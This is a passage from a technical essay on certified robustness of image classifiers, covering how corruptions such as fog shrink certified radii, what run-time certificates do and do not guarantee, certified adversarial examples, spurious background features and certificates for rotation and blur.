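Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that most empty cells will stay empty, because they contain no physically plausible picture. For images, they therefore sample a limited number of balls around pictures that developers have already collected, and weight each ball by its estimated probability in service. Each ball can take its label from the picture at its centre, so no vote is needed. But the estimate describes only the surroundings of collected pictures, so its relevance to new ones depends on how well the collection represents them. This version needs a seventh assumption, that the choice of balls is the main source of uncertainty and the errors in the individual λᵢ and Opᵢ are negligible.

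Dong's group used the model to compare ordinary training with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training almost doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated failure rate. Whether this helps the user again depends on how noisy the images are in service. For a small ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large may make the network less reliable despite its greater robustness.

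At least one later description of the model omits the true label. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, surveys 15 papers that estimate how often small random changes alter a network's output, and lists the 2021 model under "total statistical robustness". The formula for this quantity compares the output at x′ with the output at x, so a classifier that always outputs "dog" would get a perfect score.

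The 2026 article extends the approach to language models. It builds on *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from an operational profile. Zhao argues that a reliability figure is always specific to a particular user, because users bring different tasks and differ in what they count as a failure. The 2026 article proposes a research programme rather than a validated method. It treats mistakes in judging the outputs as a separate source of error.

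Others estimate reliability directly from records of a system in service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or intervenes. Some records show that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad find that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such records can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

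Salako and Muhammad's method requires knowing the right answer for every recorded decision, which can be hard to establish. Once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't, so analysts have to simulate it. The method does not model the uncertainty in these simulated answers.

### Fog, blur and noise

The operational profile can change after a system enters service. Developers can reweight the existing results if some of the conditions they tested become more common, but they need new labelled pictures for conditions they didn't test.

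A certificate for a clear photograph will rarely cover the same scene in fog. Even brightening a photograph by one grey level can take it outside a typical L2 ball, and fog usually changes it far more. A certifier can still analyse the foggy photograph, and any certificate it produces is equally sound. But the network may be wrong more often in fog, or have smaller certified radii.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the combined effect for randomized smoothing. They calculated the average certified L2 radius on test pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity, and counted the radius as zero for misclassified pictures. The table gives results for standard training with Gaussian noise and for FourierMix, their training method.

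| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, FourierMix | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.567 |
| Blur and elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.387 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.239 |

With standard training, the average certified radius on ImageNet was 74% smaller for pictures with fog and similar corruptions than for uncorrupted pictures. The overall average would fall from 0.600 to about 0.556 if these corruptions affected 10% of the inputs in service, and to about 0.378 if they affected half.

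Sun and colleagues trace the weakness to the Gaussian noise used in training. This noise has much more of its energy in fine detail than natural pictures do, so the network learns to resist fine-grained changes, whereas fog alters broad areas of light and dark. The training method FourierMix varies the pictures at every scale of detail and penalises inconsistent answers. It raised the ImageNet average for the fog group by about half, but left it 68% below the average for uncorrupted pictures. Networks trained for robustness without certificates remained accurate on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that the difficulty of recognising foggy pictures does not fully explain the shortfall.

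These results cover only smoothed networks from 2021 or earlier. The average radius also does not show how often a certified answer in fog is wrong, because a correct answer without a certificate and a wrong answer with a large one both count as zero.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), reports that adversarial training improved robustness to small changes and to many kinds of corruption, but made accuracy significantly worse under fog and changes of contrast. The more recent smoothing results of Hedayatnia and colleagues don't settle whether robustness to small changes helps current networks in fog. The "covariate shift" in their title comes from the image generator that removes the added noise, which can misestimate that noise at larger radii, and not from changes in the weather.

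In some newer methods, the certificate's guarantee depends on the source of the pictures. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures by smoothing takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Its method trains a second network to predict the result, then calibrates the predictions once so that the radii are valid with high probability. This conformal calibration normally assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures. Fog can make the answer wrong or the radius small with either method, but with calibrated predictions it can also make invalid certificates more common than the stated probability allows, which cannot happen with ordinary smoothing.

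## Does a certificate issued in service show that this output can be trusted?

Certificates from the test set almost never cover a new photograph, but a system can run the certifier on every input it receives, which is called run-time certification. The system returns the classifier's label F(x) if the certifier proves local robustness at x for a chosen ε, and otherwise abstains. Mangal and colleagues suggest that when the system abstains, it could reject the input or pass it to a person. The check does not use the true class, so it can run on unlabelled inputs.

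### A guarantee against small attacks

Theorem 5.4 of Mangal's group states that if such a system returns a label for x, then x is not an adversarial example. The theorem assumes an attacker who can move an input by at most ε. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an attacker made x by altering an original input x₀. Then x₀ lies within ε of x, because distance is the same in both directions.
2. The system returned a label, so F gives the same label everywhere within ε of x.
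3. Therefore F(x) = F(x₀). The alteration did not change the label, so x is not an adversarial example.

The system does not need access to x₀, or even information about whether anyone altered the input. Attacking x and finding no label change cannot give this guarantee.

The theorem guarantees that F gives the altered input x the same label as the original x₀, but that label may be wrong. If F mistook the original stop sign for a yield sign, it will make the same mistake on the altered picture, and the output will still have a certificate. If the alteration changed the true class, F can be wrong about x even if it was right about x₀.

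### Certified adversarial examples

Cullen and colleagues are right that "adversarial examples can also be certified". This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only attackers who stay within the certified radius.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign by an L2 distance of 1.0 so that the network returns "yield", and the certifier finds a radius of 0.3 around the altered picture. The certificate is valid, since every picture within that radius gets the label "yield", but it does not cover the original, which is 1.0 away. A system that requires a radius of at least ε = 0.3 would accept the adversarial example and return "yield" as a certified label, while one that requires ε = 1.0 would abstain.

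Cullen's group accept that an attacker known to stay within the certified radius cannot change the label. But a system in service usually cannot tell how far someone has moved an input, so the limit on the attacker is an assumption about the world, like label constancy.

The check makes a successful attack harder, because two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap. If the original has a certified radius of r and the altered picture has a certified radius of ε for another label, the attacker must have moved the picture by at least r + ε. In the example, the original's certified radius can be at most 0.7.

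The two-input network from earlier sections shows the benefit and a drawback. The attacker starts at (0.6, 0.2), where the network returns "stop" and the nearest tie is 0.283 away. The table gives the smallest L2 move that achieves each of the attacker's aims.

| Attacker's aim | No check | Check with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system return "yield" | 0.283 | 0.383 |
| Make the system abstain | Not possible | 0.183 |

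The attacker now has to move the input further to cause a wrong answer, but can prevent any answer with a smaller move. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check guarantees nothing and that an attacker can exploit it to make the system less useful. Cullen and colleagues regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable information a practitioner can act on. That seems too strong for an incomplete certifier, which may fail to certify an input because its bounds are loose. Cullen's group also warn that an attacker can learn from certificates where adversarial examples can and cannot be, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

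A large radius does not rule out an attack either. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) reports an altered ImageNet picture that the classifier mislabelled with a certified radius of 0.24, while the original picture had a radius of only 0.13. Cullen and colleagues (2025) allow that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certificates, because they often lie close to a class boundary, but they call this "only a heuristic", with no theory behind it.

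Certified answers can also be wrong when there is no attacker. In the ImageNet smoothing results that Zargarbashi's group reported, about one in five certified answers was apparently wrong.

### How often are certified outputs right?

Certified outputs may still be right more often than the rest. Let a be the network's accuracy, c₁ the share of its right answers that get a certificate, and c₂ the share of its wrong answers that do. The share of certified outputs that are right is then

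a·c₁ ÷ (a·c₁ + (1 − a)·c₂).

In the earlier example, a network classifies 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and 600 of those 800 answers have certificates. If 20 of the 200 wrong answers also have certificates, 97% of certified answers are right. If 150 of the 200 do, 80% of certified answers are right, the same as for all answers, so a certificate is no evidence of correctness. Measuring c₁ and c₂ requires labelled data.

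*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison for two simulated systems. The first is a robot that carries goods through a warehouse, whose network uses measurements of another moving object's position and motion to predict whether the two will collide. The second monitors a driver who may have to take over from a self-driving car, and its network uses data such as eye movements and heart rate to classify the driver's attentiveness into three levels. Neither network classifies photographs. The researchers split the test data according to whether a Lipschitz certifier could prove local robustness at an L2 radius of 0.05, then measured accuracy in each group.

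| True class | Accuracy with a certificate | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a collision course | 94% | 83% |
| Robot not on a collision course | 90% | about 50% |
| Driver semi-attentive | 72% | 35% |
| Driver inattentive | 90% | 28% |

The check made less difference for attentive drivers, with 88% accuracy on certified inputs and 85% on all inputs. Certificates covered well over half of the robot's test inputs and slightly under half of the driver's. Mangal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate where they are locally robust.

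The table is arranged by true class, which is unknown when the system is in service. The chance that a particular output is right also depends on how common each class is. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, gives the full counts for a different check on the robot's network, which an input passes if the network's confidence is at least 80%. Among inputs that passed, the network recognised 93% of the collision courses. But collision courses were rare in the test data, so its collision predictions for these inputs were right in only 2,302 of 3,568 cases (65%), while its predictions of no collision were right 99% of the time. A robustness check can have the same problem, so users need a separate figure for each predicted label.

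### What the controller does with the difference

The method of Calinescu and colleagues, called DeepDECS, uses these measurements to design a controller, the software that decides how the system responds to the network's output. For the robot it works in three steps:

1. Split the labelled test data by the result of the check. In each group, count how often each true class receives each label.
2. Put these frequencies into a probabilistic model of the robot's journey. The model leaves four numbers open, namely the probability that the robot waits after each combination of label and check result.
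3. Search for values of the four numbers that give at least a 90% chance of a journey without a collision, and keep those with the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

A controller can act on a certified prediction and be more cautious after an uncertified one. In their 2022 experiments, Calinescu and colleagues measured how far the best controllers fell short of those possible with perfect perception. Adding the robustness check reduced this gap from 0.20 to 0.13 for the robot and from 300 to 78 for the driver monitor. The simpler confidence check reduced it to 0.14 and 48, so it was almost as good for the robot and better for the driver monitor.

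These benefits come from the labelled test data, not from the proof of robustness. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. They point out that even a check that was always wrong would help, because the controller could reverse its result. The counts from step 1 would also reveal swapped labels, which certificates cannot do.

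The theorem assumes the measured frequencies are exact, but each additional check divides the test data into smaller groups, which makes the frequencies less certain.

The correlation can also disappear when conditions change. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has altered the landscape. Nobody would have measured how often certified outputs are right in snow. Similarly, if 3% of certified outputs are wrong on ordinary inputs, an attacker who can make large enough changes may be able to produce inputs whose certified outputs are all wrong.

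### The radius as a confidence score

Certified outputs can be expected to be right more often because the radius rises with the classifier's score. That score is the margin in the basic Lipschitz method, and the winning label's share of the votes in randomized smoothing with two labels. Sorting outputs by radius therefore gives the same order as sorting them by score. The proof adds a guarantee about neighbouring inputs, but the radius separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the score does.

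Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tested how well the distance to the nearest label change separates correct answers from wrong ones. They estimated this distance with a quick attack instead of certifying it. For an ordinary network, the median L∞ distance was 0.00089 for correct answers and 0.00017 for wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had a larger distance than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time.

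Adversarial training raised both medians, to 0.0033 and 0.00049, and left that percentage almost unchanged at 82%. In a system with a fixed ε of 0.0004, most of the ordinary network's wrong answers would fail the check, but most of the robust network's would pass. Training a network to be robust can therefore make its mistakes robust too. However, adversarial training did improve the separation for a larger network on CIFAR-10, from 93% to 95%, so a developer who retrains a network has to measure the correlation again.

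Exact radii mattered little for finding errors. With a network that Yan and Weng trained specifically to separate right from wrong answers, a slow, careful estimate of the distance gave a separation of 96.5%, and a crude estimate about 90 times as fast gave 95.7%. The distance also outperformed other confidence scores on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, which is some evidence that it remains useful when conditions change.

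*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a network that estimates angles instead of choosing labels. The average error was 3.90 degrees among outputs certified at a radius of 0.15 and 1.94 degrees among those certified at 0.25. But only 5% of the data was certified at the larger radius.

### The cost of abstaining

A system that abstains often enough can be very accurate on the inputs it answers, but it also withholds many correct answers. Yan and Weng set their thresholds to catch 95% of errors and measured how many correct answers this rejected. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

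| | CIFAR-10, distance | ImageNet, distance | ImageNet, ordinary confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstaining | 97.6% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Correct answers rejected | 13.7% | 53.1% | 47.4% |
| All pictures rejected | 15.6% | 62.6% | 58.2% |
| Errors among the remaining answers | 0.14% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Rejecting some pictures to reduce errors may be worthwhile on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the system would reject more than half of all pictures and still misclassify about one in 33 of the rest. Ordinary confidence did slightly better on ImageNet and does not require a search for a label change.

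A run-time check also withholds many correct answers when its purpose is to stop attacks. The ImageNet network from Hu's group classifies 57.0% of photographs correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with a certificate at a radius of 0.14. A check at that radius would therefore withhold more than a quarter of the network's correct answers. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the system does when it abstains, since a warehouse robot can wait but a car on a motorway can't simply stop.

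Certification also has to be fast enough to use in service. In 2019, standard smoothing took 110 seconds per photograph, which was far too slow for driving. Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz methods because a developer can calculate the Lipschitz constant in advance. In the DeepDECS experiments, the checks took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop. The slowest case was the driver monitor with both checks. The United Nations regulation that inspired this monitor allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.

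*RRISE* uses a second network, called the surrogate, to predict the result of smoothing. The surrogate needs one pass per picture instead of up to 10,000, and its certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing. After about 100,000 pictures, it has saved as much computation as its training required. Whether or not the label is correct, a positive calculated radius means that the surrogate's label matches the smoothed classifier's with high probability, and that the smoothed classifier keeps that label throughout the ball.

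The surrogate's guarantee is also weaker against attackers. An attacker's pictures do not come from the same source as the calibration pictures, so the stated probability does not apply to them. A certificate for the unaltered picture does not help, because it covers the smoothed classifier's label for the altered picture, and the system returns the surrogate's label instead. An attacker could therefore search for pictures on which the surrogate is overconfident. Ordinary smoothing avoids this weakness by drawing fresh noise for every input, including an attacker's.

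## Does stability show that the output tracks the property its label names?

A classifier's output can be stable without depending on the property its label names. An output tracks the property if it meets two conditions:

- The staying condition: the output stays the same as long as the property does, whatever else changes.
- The changing condition: the output changes when the property changes.

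A network that tracks stop signs still returns "stop" when it starts to rain or when the sign stands on a different street, but not after someone removes the sign.

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the idea of tracking in 1981 to explain what turns a true belief into knowledge. As Alston (1998) explains in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, the method that produced the belief must be one that would have produced it if it had been true and would not have produced it if it had been false.

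According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists today reject the changing condition as a requirement for knowledge. The condition implies that people can know they have hands without knowing that they are not handless victims of an all-powerful deceiver, because such a victim would still believe that there was no deceiver. A developer can ignore this problem, because they can list the changes that matter (a missing sign, a different sign) and don't have to decide whether a network knows anything.

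The encyclopedia also describes a rival condition called safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it. A certificate seems to offer something similar, because if the label is right and label constancy holds, the output is right for every picture in the epsilon-ball. But philosophers measure nearness by how easily a situation could have occurred, not by differences in pixels. A lorry could easily have been parked where the sign is now visible, and the picture of the lorry would be far outside the epsilon-ball.

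### How much of tracking a certificate covers

If label constancy holds, a certificate establishes the staying condition for changes of size up to ε. Most changes that preserve the true class are larger than ε, including fog, a new background or a sideways shift of the camera.

A certificate can never support the changing condition. If the ball contains a picture of another class, the certificate proves that the output does not change when it should, as happened with the altered MNIST digits. If the ball contains no such picture, every change of class takes the input outside the ball, which the certificate does not cover. The classifier that always answers "dog" never meets the changing condition, even though it meets the staying condition perfectly.

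### A certified classifier that uses the wrong feature

A classifier can also be accurate, certified and useful on its test set while using the wrong feature. Tramèr and colleagues construct an artificial task in which this happens. Each input is a list of numbers, and its class is +1 or −1:

- x₁ is 0.5 for class +1 and −0.5 for class −1. The true class is defined as the sign of x₁, so it flips when x₁ moves by more than 0.5 towards the other side.
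- x₂ is 1 or −1, and matches the class with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
- Each of the remaining features carries a faint, noisy trace of the class.

In the wider world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove unusual examples, which can strengthen accidental correlations. The model represents this by setting k to 1 + α for a small α, so that x₂ matches the class with probability at least 1 − α/2, or 99% for α = 0.02.

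Tramèr's group suggest a real feature of this kind, the number of bright pixels in a picture. This number is presumably a poor guide to whether a picture shows an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the 8s fairly well, and altering each pixel by up to 0.4 does not change it.

One classifier, f, returns the sign of x₂. Since x₂ is exactly 1 or −1, no change smaller than 1 can flip its sign. Every input in the dataset therefore has a certificate at an L∞ radius of 0.99, and the certified accuracy at that radius is 99%. In the model, unlike in the published proof, a few recorded labels are also wrong. If 1% of them were wrong, certified accuracy would be about 98%. The table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time.

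| Input | x₁ | x₂ | True class | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only x₁ changed | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Only x₂ changed | 0.5 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Changing x₁ breaks the changing condition, and this change has size 0.6, so it is inside the certified ball. Changing x₂ breaks the staying condition, but this change has size 2, and no certificate covers it. The certificate at the original input is valid in both cases.

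A smaller radius does not solve the problem. At ε = 0.4 the true class is constant in every ball, and f still has a certified accuracy of 99%. The theorem of Mangal's group shows that no disturbance of that size can push its accuracy on this distribution below 99%, which is a real benefit. A classifier that used x₁ would score 100%, but on 100 test inputs f would make only about one more mistake. At ε = 0.99 the x₁ classifier would get no certificates, so a developer who compared certified accuracies would pick f. In the world at large, with k = 100, the certified accuracy of f drops to 50.5%, although every input still has a certificate.

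One remedy is to randomise every feature except x₁ during training, so that only x₁ predicts the class. This works if the developer already knows which features are irrelevant. Tramèr's group tried something similar on MNIST by also rotating and shifting the training digits. The resulting networks agreed with people more often about the altered digits, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

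### Why a stable classifier can miss a relevant change

Linear algebra gives a more general reason why a stable output may not track the property its label names. Suppose a classifier computes its scores by multiplying the input by a matrix. The matrix stretches a change in the input by different factors in different directions, and its singular values are these factors along a set of perpendicular directions. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that stability depends on the largest singular value, which limits how far a small change can move the scores. The smallest singular value and the null space, the set of directions in which a change has no effect, determine whether the scores can fail to respond to a change. In general, the largest singular value does not determine the smallest.

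In the two-input network from earlier sections, the weight matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, and the Lipschitz certificate uses only the 3. For positive inputs, the network returns "stop" whenever a is larger than b, so adding 0.3 to both coordinates of (0.6, 0.2) leaves the label unchanged. If the true class depended on the total brightness a + b, the network would not detect it at all, but its certificates would be the same.

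Some insensitivity is unavoidable and even desirable. A linear classifier that maps the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture to 1,000 scores has a null space of at least 149,528 dimensions. Ignoring those dimensions is fine if they describe the background or the lighting and a serious fault if they include the object, but the largest singular value is the same in both cases.

Jacobsen's group also give a nonlinear example. The task is to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, they lie on. Their classifier measures the length of the first 490 coordinates and ignores the other ten. It is right almost 100% of the time on test data, because the ignored coordinates usually contribute little to the total length. But a change of about 0.7 in the ignored coordinates alone can move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one without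 changing the output. If the classifier's boundary lies halfway between the spheres, the certified radius at that point is at most about 0.15. The true class changes well outside the certified ball, so the certificate does not reveal the error even if label constancy holds inside the ball.

### Is robustness necessary for using the right features?

Defenders of certification can reply that robustness is a step towards tracking. Mangal and colleagues argue that it is necessary for "conceptual soundness", a model's tendency to use high-level features that people recognise as appropriate. They imagine two image classifiers, one that identifies dogs by the dog itself and another that has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs, and so labels a picture of a cat as a dog. People would not use a tennis ball to tell a dog from a cat, even though tennis balls may accompany dogs in the training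 pictures.

They argue that an adversarial example exposes the same kind of fault. The change to the picture means nothing to a person, yet it changes the label, so the network must be using something that it should not.

This argument is sound, but it supports robustness only as a necessary condition for tracking. If the true class is constant throughout a ball of inputs and the label is not, the network violates the staying condition there. The tennis-ball classifier shows why robustness is not sufficient. Suppose the tennis ball covers 60 by 60 pixels, and painting it out changes each colour value by half the full scale. This moves the picture by an L2 distance of √10,800 × 0.5, or about 52, roughly a hundred times the commonly reported radius of 0.5. The classifier could therefore have a valid certificate for "dog" on the picture of the cat and on every picture of a dog with a tennis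 ball.

There is also evidence that robust networks use features closer to the ones people use. Reznik and colleagues list several studies in which pictures designed to control the output or internal activity of adversarially trained networks also influenced human judgements and the responses of cells in monkeys' visual cortex. In earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people shown pictures on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed tended to agree with the robust one. Tramèr's group mention a result by Logan Engstrom and colleagues that bears on the changing condition, namely that it is hard to find two pictures of different classes to which a robust network gives nearly the same scores.

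Reznik's group accept these findings but point out that partial agreement between networks and people would be enough to produce them. In their own experiment, described earlier, robust networks agreed with people clearly less often than people agreed with one another. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 118 models on 106 neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks and concluded that different kinds of alignment with human vision play distinct roles in robustness. It is probably too simple to say that robust networks see more as people do.

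### Do robust networks rely more on backgrounds?

The tennis ball is a spurious feature, which means that it appears with a class in the training pictures but isn't part of what the class name means. Backgrounds are the most common example. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can make networks rely more on such features.

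Their theory concerns linear models, and a small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of two inputs, one measuring the object and the other the background, and both are positive for the class in question. For L2 changes, the exact distance to a label change is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. For L∞ changes, the score is divided by the sum of the absolute weights instead.

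| Weights (object, background) | Values (object, background) | L2 radius | L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| ½, ½ | 1, 3 | 2.83 | 2 |

Using the background as well as the object enlarges the L2 radius by 41%, because an attacker has to divide a limited perturbation between two features. Under L∞ the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so the background helps only if its values are larger than the object's. This matches the theoretical result of Moayeri's group that training against L1 or L2 attacks increases the use of spurious features, while training against L∞ attacks does so only when the spurious features have a larger scale. The radii in the table are exact, so choosing classifiers by certified radius would favor use of the background in the same way as training against attacks does.

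To test the theory, Moayeri's group compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each norm, with ordinarily trained networks of the same two designs. One test measured the background gap on ImageNet-9, in which objects are pasted onto new backgrounds. The gap is how much accuracy drops when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. The other test used Waterbirds, in which land and water birds are pasted onto land and water scenes. The scene matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but in only half of the test pictures.

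| Test | L2 networks with a larger gap than the ordinary network | L∞ networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The pattern is clear for L2, where the gaps grew almost steadily with the size of the attacks used in training. The network trained at the largest L2 radius, 5, lost 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. That radius is larger than the ones researchers usually certify on ImageNet. For L∞, the counts are close to what chance would give.

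Robust networks are also less accurate in general, and *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work in which more accurate models relied less on backgrounds. Some of the robust networks' greater reliance on backgrounds could therefore come from their lower accuracy. Moayeri's group address this with two further test sets. On pictures with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, which preserve the link between object and background, the robust networks kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy as the others. They kept a smaller share on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places. This is consistent with greater reliance on backgrounds, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects.

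In another experiment, the group gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight tint, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures also had the tint. A developer who saw only the improved robustness could not tell that it came from the tint.

However, later work by Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that L∞ changes to the training data can reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* analyses a linear classifier with one genuine and one spurious feature. The changes can help if the spurious feature's correlation with the class is moderate. If the correlation is very strong, they still help when the genuine feature is the easier of the two to separate. The experiments used only synthetic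 data, because it is hard to measure how easily a feature can be separated in real images. *Corner Cases* also cites a finding that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

Robust training for the L2 norm therefore probably increases reliance on backgrounds, while training for the L∞ norm can increase or decrease it, depending on the data. The 20 networks had adversarial training, not certified training, so the effect may be larger or smaller in networks built to be certified. These results give a developer no basis for inferring from a certificate that a network uses the object.

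### Tests that change one thing at a time

Evidence of tracking has to come from pictures in which the object and its surroundings change separately. A developer can swap the background while keeping the object to test whether the label stays the same, then remove or replace the object while keeping the background to test whether the label changes. A developer needs both tests because a classifier that always answers "dog" passes every background swap.

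Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built a dataset for work of this kind. RIVAL10 contains about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with the outline of the object marked in each. They added random noise either to the object alone or to the background alone, and measured accuracy in both cases. With a_f for the accuracy under noise on the object (the foreground), a_b for the accuracy under noise on the background, and ā for their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

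(a_b − a_f) ÷ (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise would score 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33. Adversarially trained ResNets scored lowest of all the groups tested, and much lower than ordinary ResNets.

A classifier can score low and still track the property, because the noise was meant to preserve the content of the picture, and an ideal classifier would keep its label whether the noise fell on the object or on the background. Greying out the whole background tests the staying condition more directly, since the object remains intact. In this test too, the robust ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy. Neither test addresses the changing condition, because the object is present in every picture.

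Heat maps that highlight the most influential parts of a picture are a weaker substitute for noise tests. In the RIVAL10 study, such maps overlapped with the object about equally for all the networks, even though the networks differed greatly in the noise tests.

Tests that edit pictures are limited because pasting can leave visible edges, somebody has to judge the true class of the result, and a good score covers only the kinds of change that the developer thought to include. Certificates can extend the results of such tests to nearby pictures. If a network correctly returns "stop" for a street with a sign and "no sign" for the same street without it, certificates for both pictures show that it is also correct under all the small disturbances around them, provided that label constancy holds in each ball.

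## Do certificates for rotation, blur and other physical changes close the gap?

Certificates for physical changes close part of the gap between stability and correctness. They can cover large disturbances that occur in real photographs and seldom change the true class. But the original picture's label still has to come from a source other than the certificate, and the certificate also depends on a formula for how the disturbance alters the picture.

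The formula describes the change with a few parameters, such as an angle, an amount of brightening or the strength of a blur. If g(x, κ) is the picture that results from changing x by κ, the certificate guarantees that

F(g(x, κ)) = F(x) for every κ in a stated range.

Mangal and colleagues point out that although the rotations of a picture do not form a ball in pixel space, researchers can put a ball around the rotation parameters instead. They count this in favour of research on pixel balls, because the same methods carry over.

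### Why a single parameter helps

The simplest case is a brightness change, which adds the same amount t to every pixel. In the two-input network from earlier sections, the input (0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.6 + t, 0.2 + t). Both values stay between 0 and 1 as t runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The largest change has an L∞ size of 0.4, twice the distance to the nearest tie, so no pixel ball of that size around this input can have a certificate. The table gives the results of interval arithmetic, first with a separate range for each pixel and then with t as the only input.

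| Quantity | Separate pixel ranges | t as the only input |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.6 + t |
| b | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 + t |
| 2a − b | 0.2 to 2.0 | 1.0 + t, so 0.8 to 1.4 |
| −a + 2b | −1.0 to 0.8 | −0.2 + t, so −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Score for "stop" | 0.2 to 2.0 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Score for "yield" | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lower limit on the margin | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Giving each pixel its own range allows one to brighten while the other darkens, and the network returns "yield" for some of those pictures. When t is the only input, the two pixels change together, and "stop" is certified for the whole range of t.

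Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the grid of weights is called a kernel. *Verification of Neural Networks against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (2024) covers camera shake, box blur (a plain average over a square) and sharpening, using kernels that depend linearly on their parameters. If the strength s runs from 0 (no blur) to 1 (full blur), the result is (1 − s) times the original picture plus s times the fully blurred one. All the possible results therefore lie on a straight line between those two pictures, and a verifier can treat s just like t.

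### Certifying a rotation

Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but it is harder because it moves the contents of the picture. If an MNIST digit turns by five degrees, a stroke ten pixels from the centre moves by 10 × 0.087, or about 0.87 of a pixel. A white pixel at the edge of the stroke can fall from 1 to about 0.13, an L∞ change of 0.87, which is almost 28 times the usual radius of 8/255 for photographs. A ball large enough to contain the rotated digit would be useless, because at a radius of 0.5 the balls around all digits already contain the same plain grey image.

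Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a fast tool for such changes called Super-DeepG. Their group, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that find runways during landing. For a rotation, the tool works as follows:

1. Split the range of angles into short intervals, for example of one degree.
2. For each pixel of the rotated picture, turn its position back by the angle θ to find where its content came from. That point usually lies between four original pixels, so take a weighted average of them. The pixel's value is now a function of θ alone.
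3. Compute this value at a few angles in the interval. Fit one straight line below the computed values and another above them, as closely as possible.
4. The curve may cross these lines between the computed angles. Use a Lipschitz constant to limit how far it can cross, and move each line outwards by that amount.
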